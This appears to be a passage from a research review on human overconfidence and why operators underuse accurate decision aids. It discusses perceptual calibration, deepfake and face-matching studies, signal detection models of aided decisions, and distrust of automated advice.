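For a long time, psychologists thought that overconfidence hardly applied to perception. Baranski and Petrusic recount Robyn Dawes's 1980 proposal that people overrate their intellect but underrate the accuracy of their senses. Most earlier experiments on perception had found underconfidence.

Baranski and Petrusic suspected that the tasks had been too easy. In their first two experiments, students judged which of two short lines on a screen was nearer to a central marker, or farther from it. In the third, they saw a small square for a twentieth of a second and reported which side had a gap. The table shows the easiest and hardest cases in each condition, leaving out a group in the second experiment who received feedback.

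| Task | Cases | Right | Average confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, accuracy rewarded | Easiest | 97.7% | 91.1% | −6.6 |
| | Hardest | 79.6% | 78.3% | −1.3 |
| Lines, under time pressure | Easiest | 89.0% | 88.4% | −0.6 |
| | Hardest | 61.7% | 74.7% | +13.0 |
| Lines, with harder pairs | Easiest | 88.7% | 81.0% | −7.7 |
| | Hardest | 58.9% | 75.8% | +16.9 |
| Gap in a square | Easiest | 78.0% | 77.2% | −0.8 |
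| | Hardest | 63.4% | 73.0% | +9.6 |

This is the hard-easy effect, which researchers already knew from tests of general knowledge. People are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, and the switch happens at roughly 80% correct. As a task gets harder, their confidence falls much less than their accuracy does.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is far larger in cases that mislead the eye. In the second experiment, people's accuracy on one pair of lines depended on which side of the screen the farther line was on. With it on one side, they were right 87% of the time and their confidence was 80%. In the mirror-image arrangement, they were right only 26% of the time, yet their confidence was 78%, and the more confident they were, the less often they were right. Face pairs that look deceptively alike could have a similar effect.

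The same students were overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others within a single session, so a person's overconfidence is not fixed. An operator's overconfidence in an easy training exercise may be quite different from their overconfidence on hard cases at work. The hard cases matter most because those are where an operator is most likely to disagree with a good aid. A tester should therefore calculate overconfidence separately for easy and hard cases.

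### How chance can imitate overconfidence

Part of the hard-easy effect can arise without any bias in what people believe. Someone who is guessing should rate their confidence at 50%, the lowest point on the usual scale, so any error in their ratings can only make them look overconfident. Someone who is always right should say 100%, so any error can only make them look underconfident. Random error in the ratings therefore produces overconfidence on the hardest tasks and underconfidence on the easiest.

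Sorting cases by how many people got them right creates a further problem, because some cases will look hard only through bad luck. In their experiments with lines, Baranski and Petrusic largely avoided this by using the distances on the screen to decide in advance which pairs were hard. They grouped the gaps in the square after seeing the scores, but each position had about 400 trials, so luck would have had little effect on the grouping.

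Luck is a more serious problem when researchers sort people by score. Psychologists often report that the worst performers overrate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Köbis and colleagues found it in their test with 16 videos, where overconfidence and accuracy correlated at −0.48. But overconfidence is the estimated score minus the actual score, so anyone who has bad luck on the test looks both less able and more overconfident. If all the participants had been equally able, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and the actual figure was 11.6. Many of the worst performers may therefore have been no less able than anyone else. Köbis and colleagues note that the effect is often partly mechanical, since low scorers have more room to overestimate.

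A tester can avoid this by ranking operators on one half of the cases and measuring their overconfidence on the other half, because luck in the first half won't affect the results in the second.

### People's belief that they can spot deepfakes

Much of the recent evidence on overconfidence concerns deepfakes, which are realistic videos, images or recordings that AI has altered or generated. Köbis and colleagues showed 210 people 16 short videos and told them that each had a 50% chance of being a deepfake. Participants were right 57.6% of the time, but their confidence in each answer averaged about 78%. Accuracy ranged from 47% on the hardest video to 78% on the easiest, while average confidence stayed between about 74% and 83% and matched accuracy only on the three easiest videos. People also overestimated their total scores, even though accurate estimates earned them money. That overestimate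 was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, judging from the published test statistic.

People can look overconfident when they rate individual judgments and underconfident when they estimate their total score. In *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, Somoray and Miller (2023) tested 454 people on 20 videos. Participants were 74% confident on the average video but right on only 61%. Yet they guessed that they had got about ten of the 20 right, when the average was about 12.

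Somoray and Miller suggest that people rely on a feeling of certainty when judging a single video but think about the odds when they look back over the whole test. They also offer a simpler explanation, that people tend to choose the middle of a rating scale. The middle of a scale from 50% to 100% is 75%, almost exactly the average that participants gave. Measuring only one of the two beliefs, about a single video or about the whole test, could therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about the other. Somoray and Miller found no Dunning-Kruger effect, and participants who scored higher were slightly more confident.

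Studies from 2026 mostly report overconfidence again. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people distinguishing AI-generated videos from human-made ones were right 62.5% of the time, and the lowest-scoring quarter were the most overconfident. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that listeners distinguished synthetic voices from human ones at about chance level (d′ of about zero), but made many of their errors with high confidence, both when they mistook human voices for AI and when they mistook AI voices for human. More than half said their confidence had declined during the task, so they had some sense of how hard it was.

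*People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research from two Australian universities in which AI-generated faces fooled even people with exceptional face-recognition skills. Many people rely on visual flaws that were common in older AI images but are absent from newer ones. Their confidence may have been justified with older images, so an organisation that tests its operators' judgement of fakes needs to repeat the test as the fakes improve.

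All these tasks were hard, with accuracy between chance and about 63%, and the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence at that level. The results do not show that people who match passport photographs with 80% accuracy are also overconfident, or that overconfident people refuse help. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), which also found that participants were more confident than accurate, suggests that people who overrate their ability to detect deepfakes may be less willing to seek automated assistance, but notes that the experiment did not measure this.

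### Face matching and trained operators

The clearest counterexample is the face matching experiment by Carragher and colleagues, in which 160 participants underestimated their own accuracy. Before seeing any pairs, they expected on average to score 72% alone. After judging 40 pairs without feedback, they guessed that they had scored 64%, when they had scored 82%. They had apparently taken the difficulty of the task as a sign that they were doing badly.

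Participants also expected too little of the team. Although they knew the aid was 95% accurate, they expected, on average, to score only 81.5% with its help, slightly less than they had just scored alone. Only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the aid.

Participants varied widely around this average. Their estimates of their unaided accuracy ranged from 20% to 99%, while their actual scores ranged from 52.5% to 100%. If the errors followed a normal curve, the published averages and spreads imply that roughly one participant in six overestimated their score. An organisation might therefore find that most of its operators need to trust their own perception more and a few need to trust it less. Somoray and Miller found that people can underestimate their total score while being overconfident about each case. Carragher and colleagues' participants might have done the same, but the experiment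 didn't collect confidence ratings on individual pairs.

These participants were novices, and evidence about the confidence of trained professionals is scarce. Baranski and Petrusic reviewed earlier research, mostly on knowledge and forecasting, and concluded that experts are sometimes better calibrated in their own field than lay people. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied aided visual detection in 36 military personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. The personnel searched sonar images, sometimes with software that circled possible targets, and rated their confidence in each object they reported from 1 to 5.

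Their resolution, on the same index as in the ten-case example, was 0.74 without the aid and 0.75 with it. A correct report had roughly a three-in-four chance of being rated higher than a false alarm. After a night without sleep, the figure fell to 0.70, because the operators became more confident in their false alarms while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same. The study shows that trained operators have some idea of when they are wrong, and that they have less of one when tired. It can't show whether they overrate themselves, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular share of correct answers.

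### Ratings that mislead

Many questionnaires have the same limitation, and some include no test of ability. PsyPost's *New research links personality traits to confidence in recognizing artificial intelligence deception* describes a study that asked people how well they could recognise deepfakes but never tested them. Such a study can compare the confidence of different groups, but it can't show that anyone is overconfident. Nor can a single rating of agreement with "I am good at matching faces", even when a test follows, because "strongly agree" doesn't correspond to any particular score.

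Ratings that operators give after working with an aid are also hard to interpret. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, after the aided part, participants estimated how well they would have done on it without help. Their average estimate was 69%, up from 64% before they used the aid, and their self-confidence rose from 5.9 to 6.3 out of 10. Carragher and colleagues could not tell whether participants had given themselves credit for answers that the aid supplied or their estimates had drifted back towards the 72% they started with.

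If operators have already seen the aid's verdict when they rate their confidence in a case, the rating reflects trust in the aid as well as confidence in their own eyes, because agreeing with a reliable aid is a good reason to be more confident. Hainguerlot and colleagues separated the two by measuring confidence in a different session, four days before or after the one in which participants received hints about the right answer. They were also concerned that asking for confidence ratings might change how people used the hints.

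General self-confidence is a poor substitute for either kind of estimate. Participants in Carragher and colleagues' experiment rated their face matching ability before the test, after the unaided part and after the aided part, and none of these ratings correlated significantly with their accuracy. Even their estimates of the score they had just achieved had a correlation of only 0.18 with their actual score. Selecting operators by asking applicants how good they are at matching faces would therefore be little better than choosing at random.

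## Testing whether overconfidence causes the shortfall

A team can have overconfident operators and fall short of its benchmark without one causing the other. The contingent-criterion model makes the supposed link testable because it specifies how much weight operators should give the aid's verdict if they overestimate their own sensitivity.

### How overconfidence would shrink the criterion shift

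Hainguerlot and colleagues derive the link from how much evidence an impression provides. An impression, x, is measured in standard deviations and averages +d′/2 for targets and −d′/2 for non-targets. If impressions of both are normally distributed with the same spread, an impression of x multiplies the odds that a target is present by e^(d′x). For the operator in the earlier example, whose d′ is 1.8, an impression of +1 multiplies those odds by about 6.

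The aid's verdict is evidence too. When an aid that is right 90% of the time reports a target, that is worth 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2. Logarithms of odds can be added, so the operator should answer "target" whenever

ln[r/(1 − r)] + d′x > 0

where r is the aid's reliability. The two terms cancel at x = −2.2/1.8, or −1.22, which is the best criterion after a "target" verdict.

Suppose the operator believes their d′ to be 3.92, which is 2.18 times its true value. They now treat an impression of +1 as worth 50 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. The verdict is still worth 9 to 1 to them, but it counts for less beside what they think they have seen. The terms cancel at −2.2/3.92, or −0.56, so the operator shifts less than half as far as they should. In general,

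shift used = best shift × d′ / believed d′

Over 1,000 cases, this operator overrules about 65 of the aid's correct verdicts and 63 of its wrong ones, instead of 15 and 37. Team accuracy falls from about 92% to just under 90%, slightly below the aid's accuracy on its own.

The table repeats the calculation for other degrees of overconfidence. The figures are theoretical. They assume that the operator sees equally well with and without the aid and is wrong only about their own ability.

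| Accuracy the operator believes they have alone | Believed d′ ÷ true d′ | Shift | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% (correct) | 1.00 | 1.22 | 92.2% |
| 90% | 1.42 | 0.86 | 91.6% |
| 95% | 1.83 | 0.67 | 90.7% |
| 97.5% | 2.18 | 0.56 | 89.8% |
| 99.9% | 3.43 | 0.36 | 87.7% |

Moderate overconfidence does little harm here. An operator who thinks they are right 90% of the time, but is actually right 82% of the time, loses about half a percentage point of accuracy. Their accuracy falls well below the aid's only if they believe they are almost never wrong.

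Many real teams score well below their aid. In the face matching study by Hua and colleagues, participants scored 13 percentage points lower than their aid. For overconfidence alone to explain that result, the average participant would have had to believe they could score about 99% unaided. In Carragher and Hancock's Experiment 1a, where the gap was 14 points, the average participant would have had to believe they were almost infallible. These estimates are rough because they treat each group as one average person, but they suggest that something other than overconfidence causes at least part of a shortfall this large.

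Underrating the aid can produce the same shift as overrating oneself. Someone who judged their own d′ correctly but thought the aid was right 73% of the time instead of 90% would also shift by 0.56.

### Overconfident people did not shift less

Hainguerlot and colleagues tested the formula directly. Their 69 participants, whose confidence ratings are described in the previous section, judged which of two circles contained more dots. Each pair appeared for 0.7 seconds, and the researchers adjusted the difference in the number of dots so that each person would be right about 70% of the time.

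In one session, the researchers measured participants' confidence when they had no help. In the other, a symbol appeared before the circles. On half of the 512 trials it was a triangle, which pointed to the side with more dots 75% of the time. On the rest it was a diamond, which carried no information. The researchers explained the symbols and their reliability to participants and paid them for correct answers.

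To estimate believed d′, Hainguerlot and colleagues compared each person's stated confidence with how often they were right, converting both to logarithms of odds. In the ten-case example, Ana was right on 75% of the pairs she rated 90%, so she claimed odds of 9 to 1 when the true odds were 3 to 1. Because the logarithm of 9 is twice the logarithm of 3, she treated her evidence on those pairs as twice as strong as it was. In the experiment, participants' average confidence was 8 percentage points above their accuracy, and their believed d′ averaged 2.18 times their true d′.

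Participants were right 73% of the time with the diamond and 77% with the triangle. If they had made the best use of the triangle, they would have been right 80% of the time. On average, they shifted their criterion only 53% as far as they should have.

Hainguerlot and colleagues used each person's confidence ratings to predict how far that person would shift. The predicted shifts averaged 0.58 standard deviations and the actual shifts averaged 0.49, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages fit the overconfidence explanation well.

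But the predictions failed for individuals. People who overrated themselves more were predicted to shift less, but the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.16, or 0.07 without one unusual participant. Neither figure was statistically significant. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain the weak correlation, because both measures were consistent enough that a perfect link should have produced a correlation of about 0.9. A Bayesian analysis found the data 3.8 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one of unknown size.

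With 69 people, the study was too small to rule out a weak link. Its correlation of 0.16 is compatible with true values from slightly below zero to nearly 0.4. Hainguerlot and colleagues also had to assume that each person was equally overconfident in both sessions, which were four days apart. Even so, the result rules out the simple explanation that overconfidence determines how far people shift. The averages may match only because two common biases happen to be similar in size. Hainguerlot and colleagues note that a 2015 study by Ackermann and Landy, which did not collect confidence ratings, also found that misjudging one's own perception did not cause people to shift too little.

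#### Did overconfident people look less carefully?

Hainguerlot and colleagues then looked for another way overconfidence could lower accuracy. Participants' average d′ was about the same with the triangle (1.21) as with the diamond (1.26), but it tended to fall more in the more overconfident people (correlation −0.27). One possible reason is that overconfident people thought they were already doing well and took the triangle as a chance to put in less effort.

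This finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers had not predicted it, and overconfidence accounted for only about 7% of the variation. More seriously, the measure of change in d′ was unreliable. When the researchers split the trials in half, the change in one half was almost unrelated to the change in the other (a reliability of 0.06, where 1 is perfect). A measure that noisy should not correlate with anything above about 0.25, so the observed correlation was probably partly due to luck, unless the true reliability was higher. Hainguerlot and colleagues suggest that they had too few trials to measure it well, and they acknowledge that they arrived at the loss-of-effort explanation after the fact.

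If the effect is real, telling operators to give the aid more weight would not help, because an operator who looks less carefully will miss some of the aid's errors even with the right criterion.

#### Is a triangle a fair substitute for an algorithm?

A triangle that is right 75% of the time is mathematically equivalent to an aid with 75% reliability, but the two may differ psychologically. The triangle appears before the circles and is not based on any analysis of them, so it is not a rival judgement. A participant therefore has no reason to think "I can see this better than it can", the thought that supposedly leads an officer to overrule face recognition software.

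Participants also had far less to lose by relying on themselves than operators with a 95% aid do. The 75% cue was about as accurate as the participants were alone, and even perfect use of it would have added only 7 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people combine what they see with a known probability, but weaker evidence about how they respond when a machine's answer differs from their own.

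In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) used advisers that did give rival judgements. Their 89 participants estimated the direction a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence, then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence before giving a final answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers, some of them 20 percentage points more or less accurate than the participant. Zonca and colleagues compared the final answers with the best possible answers given the same information.

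Participants gave too much weight to their own judgements and their own confidence, and the loss was worst with the better advisers. In the second experiment, the researchers told people how accurate they and the adviser had been, and how well each one's confidence matched the results, but the errors persisted. A mistaken belief about their own accuracy therefore can't be the whole cause. However, how well participants used advice did depend on how well calibrated they were and how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so the study doesn't rule out overconfidence as a partial cause.

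### Working with a better aid and a worse one

Wiczorek and Meyer tested the trust-against-self-confidence hypothesis with an aid that made its own judgement of each case. Eighty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors. Each picture showed vertical bars whose length was an imperfect sign of whether a product was faulty. Half the products were faulty. One second after the picture appeared, the aid displayed a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass".

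Half the students had an aid that was right 90% of the time (d′ of 2.6) and half had one that was right 70% of the time (d′ of 1.05). The researchers had chosen the bar lengths so that people working alone would be more accurate than the weaker aid and less accurate than the better one, and the students' unaided d′ was 1.8. After practising with feedback, the students judged 60 products alone and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. They then practised on 80 products with the aid, rated their trust in it on the same scale, and judged 200 more. During the tests, half the students in each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

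The results for team d′ were as follows.

| | Person alone | Aid alone | Team without feedback | Team with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worse aid | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not perform significantly better than students working alone. The students with the better aid had almost exactly the same ability and aid as the operator in the worked example, whose benchmark is a d′ of 2.84. With a neutral criterion, a d′ of 2.0 corresponds to 84% correct and the benchmark to 92%. An operator who overrated their own d′ by a factor of 2.18 would still score 90%.

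#### Trust predicted reliance and self-confidence did not

Students rated their confidence in themselves (3.5) about as highly as their trust in the better aid (3.4), although the aid was much more accurate. This is what we would expect if overconfidence led people to use a good aid too little.

The individual ratings gave less support to the overconfidence explanation. Students who trusted the aid more after practice relied on it more when it displayed "Pass" (a correlation of 0.31) and had a higher team d′ (0.32), though trust did not predict how they responded to "Sort out". Self-confidence did not predict team d′ or how students responded to either message.

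However, the comparison somewhat favors trust over self-confidence. The correlations cover all 80 students, and those with the better aid trusted it more, relied on it more and scored higher. Judging from the published differences between the groups, the quality of the aid could produce correlations of about 0.3 even if trust made no difference among people using the same aid. It could not have raised the correlations for self-confidence in this way, because students rated their self-confidence before they encountered either aid. They also gave only a single rating on a five-point scale, which measured self-confidence rather than overconfidence. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that practice with feedback may already have corrected some students' overconfidence.

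#### Feedback improved performance without reducing self-confidence

Feedback raised the d′ of students with the better aid from 2.0 to 2.5, close to the aid's own 2.6. The average amount by which these students shifted their criterion in response to the aid's verdicts also rose, from about 0.7 to between 1.1 and 1.2. The optimal shift was 1.2.

Wiczorek and Meyer had expected feedback to work by raising trust, lowering self-confidence or both. Trust was practically the same with feedback (3.4) as without it (3.3). Confidence after the aided test was higher with feedback (4.0) than without it (3.2), although students were rating decisions they had made with the aid's help. The ratings therefore don't show that feedback worked in either of the expected ways.

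The size of the shift also explains only part of the shortfall. An operator who consistently shifted by 0.7 with this aid would reach a d′ of about 2.7, but the students without feedback reached only 2.0. Some of the gap arises because the students varied a good deal, and some hardly responded to the aid. The rest suggests that students judged the products less carefully or less consistently when they had the aid. That would fit Hainguerlot and colleagues' suggestion about reduced effort, though Wiczorek and Meyer did not test it.

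#### Was the worse aid overused?

Students trusted the worse aid much less than themselves (2.5 versus 3.5), yet they followed it to some extent and ended with a lower d′ than they had alone. If people simply relied on whichever they rated more highly, the students would have ignored the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse. It was one of their main reasons for giving up overconfidence as the main cause of disuse, because they reasoned that an overconfident person should not defer to an inferior aid. They propose instead that people treat the job as teamwork and try to use both contributions, however good each one is.

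Under the contingent-criterion model, the best policy was to give even the worse aid some weight, because a verdict that is 70% accurate still carries some information. Meyer and Kuchar's shortcut formula gives a best team d′ of about 1.9, slightly above the 1.8 that students achieved alone. The best criterion shift was about 0.5, and students' shifts averaged between 0.3 and 0.4 without feedback and between 0.5 and 0.6 with it. On average, they gave the worse aid about the right weight, so their performance fell for some other reason, possibly the same loss of care or consistency as with the better aid.

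So the result counts against the idea that operators switch between themselves and the aid depending on which they trust more. It counts less against the idea that overconfidence makes them give the aid too little weight, because in that model even an overconfident operator gives some weight to every informative aid.

### People who thought they could beat the aid gained least

The best evidence for the overconfidence explanation comes from the face matching experiment by Carragher and colleagues. With the 95% accurate aid, participants' accuracy rose from 82% to 91%, still below the aid's own.

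Carragher and colleagues measured each person's gain as a share of the improvement possible for them. Someone who made ten errors alone and five with the aid would have a gain of 50%. The median gain was 22% for the 25 people who thought they were better than the aid and 60% for everyone else. The two groups had been about equally accurate alone, so the difference was not due to the self-trusting group being more skilled.

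Other measures showed the same pattern. The 130 people who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 30 who did not. The difference between trust and self-confidence correlated at 0.32 with the share of improvement gained. Carragher and colleagues registered these predictions before collecting the data. They also asked about trust and self-confidence before participants used the aid, so experience with it could not have shaped the answers. An earlier sample of 101 people had shown the same pattern, but those participants answered the questions at the end.

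People who trusted the aid did worse on the two pairs it got wrong, averaging 1.06 correct answers compared with 1.33 for people who did not trust it. Because the aid was wrong on only two of the 40 pairs, this did little to offset the benefit of accepting its correct answers.

These results show that people's beliefs correlate with how much they gain from an aid, but it is less clear that beliefs about their own ability are the ones that matter. Self-confidence alone correlated weakly with the gain (−0.17), and participants' estimates of their own accuracy correlated even more weakly (−0.11, not statistically significant). Their estimates of the aid's accuracy correlated more strongly (0.25). Those estimates averaged 88%, although participants had been told the aid was 95% accurate. Some of the 25 participants who thought they could outperform the aid may have rated their own accuracy modestly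 and the aid's even lower.

There were also too few of them to account for the team's shortfall. Suppose that thinking oneself better than the aid really did cause the smaller gain, and that the 25 could have been brought up to the level of the others. Average accuracy would have risen by only about 1 percentage point, from 91% to 92%. (This treats the median gains as if they were averages, so it is only approximate.)

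The other 135 mostly had no overconfidence to correct, since the group as a whole underestimated its unaided score. Someone who believed their unaided score would be 64%, the group's average guess, and knew the aid was right 95% of the time should have accepted nearly every verdict and scored about 95%. Using the 88% reliability that participants estimated for the aid hardly changes this prediction. The average participant's stated beliefs therefore predict almost no shortfall in this experiment, but the actual shortfall was nearly 4 points. Unmeasured overconfidence about individual pairs might account for some of it.

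### Why correlations cannot settle the question

All the evidence so far compares people who differ in self-confidence. They may also differ in other ways, so their self-confidence could predict their behaviour without causing it. For example, someone who dislikes computers might rate the aid low, rate themselves high by comparison and overrule it often. A careless participant might exaggerate on the questionnaire and also ignore the aid's verdicts.

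The absence of a correlation would not rule out overconfidence as a cause either. In the formula, the shift depends on what operators believe about the aid as well as about themselves. If their beliefs about the aid vary more than their beliefs about themselves, overconfidence could reduce everyone's shift and still predict very little about who shifts least.

Relying on an aid can also change people's self-confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who relied more on AI advice in a planning task became more confident in both themselves and the AI, regardless of their initial confidence. Receiving advice did not in itself change self-confidence on average. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' self-confidence followed the confidence that an AI expressed.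 Their self-confidence remained higher after working with a highly confident AI, even once the AI was gone. Self-confidence ratings that operators give after months of working with an aid may therefore reflect the aid's influence more than the reasons they use it as they do.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) found that people's self-confidence was closely tied to whether they accepted an AI's recommendations. It projected performance gains of around 50% from adjusting self-confidence to suit each decision. That projection assumes complete control over how confident people feel, which the paper calls unrealistic. It also treats the correlation as causal by assuming that a person whose confidence has been lowered will behave like someone who was unsure to begin with.

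### An experiment that changes only self-confidence

To find out whether overconfidence causes disuse, a researcher would have to raise or lower self-confidence in randomly chosen people without changing their eyesight, the images or the aid. Psychologists already know how to change self-confidence. In *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, Van Marcke et al. (2024) gave students three simple visual tasks, such as judging whether a field contained more red or blue dots. During practice, the students received invented scores that placed them above, near or below other participants. They then did the task without feedback and rated each answer on a six-point scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct".

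Average confidence was 4.79 after flattering scores, 4.64 after average ones and 4.41 after discouraging ones, but accuracy did not change. In a second experiment, students practised on easy, medium or hard cases and received truthful feedback. Those who had practised on easy cases were later more confident than those who had practised on hard ones, again with no difference in accuracy. Both effects on confidence lasted through all 216 test trials.

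Researchers can also raise confidence by changing the images. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026), a review of more than 50 studies, reports that people usually become more confident when the evidence for both possible answers is made stronger, even if they are no more accurate. Invented scores or easy practice would be better for testing decision aids, because every group could then see the same images. Rahnev warns that most such methods have only moderate effects.

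*Thinking without knowing* reports a blackjack experiment in which changing participants' confidence in their strategy affected how much risk they took and how much information they looked for. The effect came mainly from participants whose confidence was lowered, most of whom had been overconfident. The result may not hold when someone is deciding whether to overrule an algorithm.

Van Marcke et al. studied unaided judgments, but their method could be extended to aided ones. After practice designed to raise or lower their self-confidence, participants would judge some cases alone and then others with an aid they had all been told was 90% reliable. The unaided cases would show whether the practice had changed confidence without changing accuracy. The researcher would also have to ask participants how reliable they thought the aid was, since someone who found the task easy may assume that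 it is easy for the aid too.

Suppose that participants are right 82% of the time alone, and that one group comes to believe this while the other comes to believe it is right 90% of the time. The formula predicts that the first group would shift its criterion by 1.22 and the second by 0.86, but that their team accuracies would differ by only 0.6 percentage points. If people vary about as much as they did in the studies by Wiczorek and Meyer and by Carragher and colleagues, the researcher would need roughly 45 people in each group to detect the difference in shift, and about 2,000 in each to detect the difference in accuracy. An experiment that measured only accuracy could therefore easily miss a real effect.

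If the more confident group shifted less, overconfidence would be a cause of disuse, and the size of the difference would indicate how much of the shortfall correcting overconfidence could recover. If confidence changed but the shift did not, the overconfidence explanation would be wrong for that task, even if surveys found that self-assured operators overrule the aid more often. If the confident group shifted normally but saw less well with the aid than without it, that would support the idea that overconfident people make less effort when they have help.

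## Other reasons why operators overrule a better algorithm

Operators can know exactly how accurate they are and still overrule a more accurate aid. Some of the clearest examples come from experiments in which students searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers.

### Choosing to be paid for one's own decisions

In the task described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students saw about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, for about three-quarters of a second each. Roughly half the slides contained one soldier, who was sometimes easy to spot and sometimes well hidden. For each slide, the students answered "present" or "absent", rated their confidence, and only then saw the answer of a "contrast detector", a program that supposedly scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a person. At the end, some students learned how many errors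 they and the detector had made.

The students then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had on 200 trials.

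Overconfidence doesn't easily explain these choices, because the researchers had just told the students their scores. To still be overconfident, a student would have had to disbelieve the scores or expect them not to apply to the ten slides that counted.

The students lost very little money by relying on themselves. A student who made 50 errors on 200 slides could expect to earn $3.75 from their own decisions and about $4.38 from those of an aid that made 25 errors. Many people might give up about 60 cents to be paid for their own work. The students also had to accept all the aid's decisions or none, so the percentages don't show how often they would have overruled it case by case.

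### Perceived utility and the reasons people gave

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that reliance on an aid depends on its "perceived utility", which is how reliable operators think the aid is compared with themselves. They expect operators to overrate themselves, as people do when they exaggerate their part in a group's work. Operators can also misjudge the aid, because at first they have only stereotypes about machines to judge it by. Disuse follows when the two errors together make the aid seem less useful than it is.

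If operators use an aid only when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, making the aid more reliable should not increase its use until they believe it is more accurate than they are. An operator who is right 80% of the time but believes the figure is 90% would treat an 82% aid and an 88% aid alike. The contingent-criterion model predicts a more gradual change, since even an overconfident operator should give the better aid more weight.

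*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) identifies causes other than misjudgement (an appraisal error). An operator may fail to notice the choice between the aid and their own judgement (a recognition error), or knowingly choose the option with the worse expected result (an action error). Correcting overconfidence can help only with appraisal errors.

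The students' written explanations in one of the soldier experiments suggest that appraisal was not the only reason they relied on themselves. Nearly a quarter (23%) said they had done so because they trusted the detector less. Among students whose detector had made about as many errors as they had, 71% said, correctly, that choosing it would not earn them any more, so their choice was not a mistake.

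Other students felt they ought to rely on themselves. One thought it more "fair" to be paid for their own performance. Nine of the 54 students with an automated aid gave this kind of reason, compared with 24 of the 55 whose aid was another person. A sense of duty may explain some disuse, but it can't explain why anyone would rely less on a machine's advice than on a person's. The students gave all these explanations after choosing, so some may be justifications they thought of later.

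### Distrust of the machine

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) changed only the apparent source of the advice, to separate distrust from overconfidence. In the study, 372 Danish primary care doctors judged whether hypothetical patients had a urinary tract infection, first from the symptoms and then with a test result. Some doctors got the result from a dipstick, the usual quick urine test, and others from an AI tool that analysed patient data. The two sources were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

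Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because overconfident doctors would have discounted the dipstick too. Many doctors said they didn't understand how the tool turned data into a diagnosis. The doctors who ignored the tool worked in clinics that used less technology, but they practised and prescribed similarly to the other doctors.

Lack of experience with the AI also affected how doctors read its results. The dipstick detects 81% of infections but gives a correct negative for only 58% of patients without one. A negative result therefore cuts the odds of infection to about a third, while a positive result nearly doubles them. Doctors allowed for this difference when the result came from a dipstick, but they treated positive and negative results from the AI as equally informative. They responded about correctly to a positive AI result but too little to a negative one, and they prescribed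 antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

An organisation can check for distrust by asking operators to estimate both the aid's accuracy and their own, then comparing the estimates with test scores. It can also present the same advice under two labels, one of which attributes it to a machine, as Huang and colleagues did. Distrustful operators will resist the advice more when they think it comes from a machine, whereas overconfident ones will resist it equally under either label.

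### Expecting the machine to be nearly perfect

People may also trust a machine too much at first and then lose that trust. Before one of the soldier experiments, students about to work with the contrast detector predicted that it would make about 14 errors on 200 slides, although the instructions said it was not perfect. Students about to see a previous participant's answers predicted 46 errors from that person.

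In three experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found that people rated automated aids more favourably than human ones but were more likely to underuse them. The researchers' explanation is that people have a "perfect automation" schema: they expect machines to hardly ever fail, so they lose trust in a machine after one obvious error, though the same error by a human helper would be unsurprising. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the mismatch between what students said and what they did, and did not directly observe the loss of trust.

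Older research on monitoring also suggests that people react more to changes in an aid's performance than to its average reliability. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, people in a flight simulator monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. They relied on it too much when its accuracy stayed constant, whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. People whose system switched between the two levels every ten minutes relied on it appropriately, perhaps because the changes had made them sceptical.

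Even without an obvious error, an operator may think that the aid has failed far more often than it has. If the student with 50 errors on 200 slides and the aid with 25 made their errors independently, they would disagree on about 62 slides, and the aid would be right on about 44 of those. But a student who assumed that their own answers were correct would count all 62 as errors by the aid, more than four times the 14 they had expected. Overconfidence would then have caused the distrust, so an operator's low opinion of the aid doesn't rule out overconfidence unless they formed that opinion before seeing any of the aid's verdicts.

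Operators who know an aid's reliability beforehand may not expect it to be perfect. Carragher and colleagues' participants, for instance, estimated their aid's accuracy to be lower than the figure they had been given. Inflated expectations are more likely to be a problem when an organisation introduces an aid without giving accuracy figures.

Operators may overrule the aid because an obvious error has destroyed their trust in it, and the timing of their overrulings can help to identify this cause. They will overrule the aid much more often after the error than before, whereas overconfident operators would overrule it too often from the first day.

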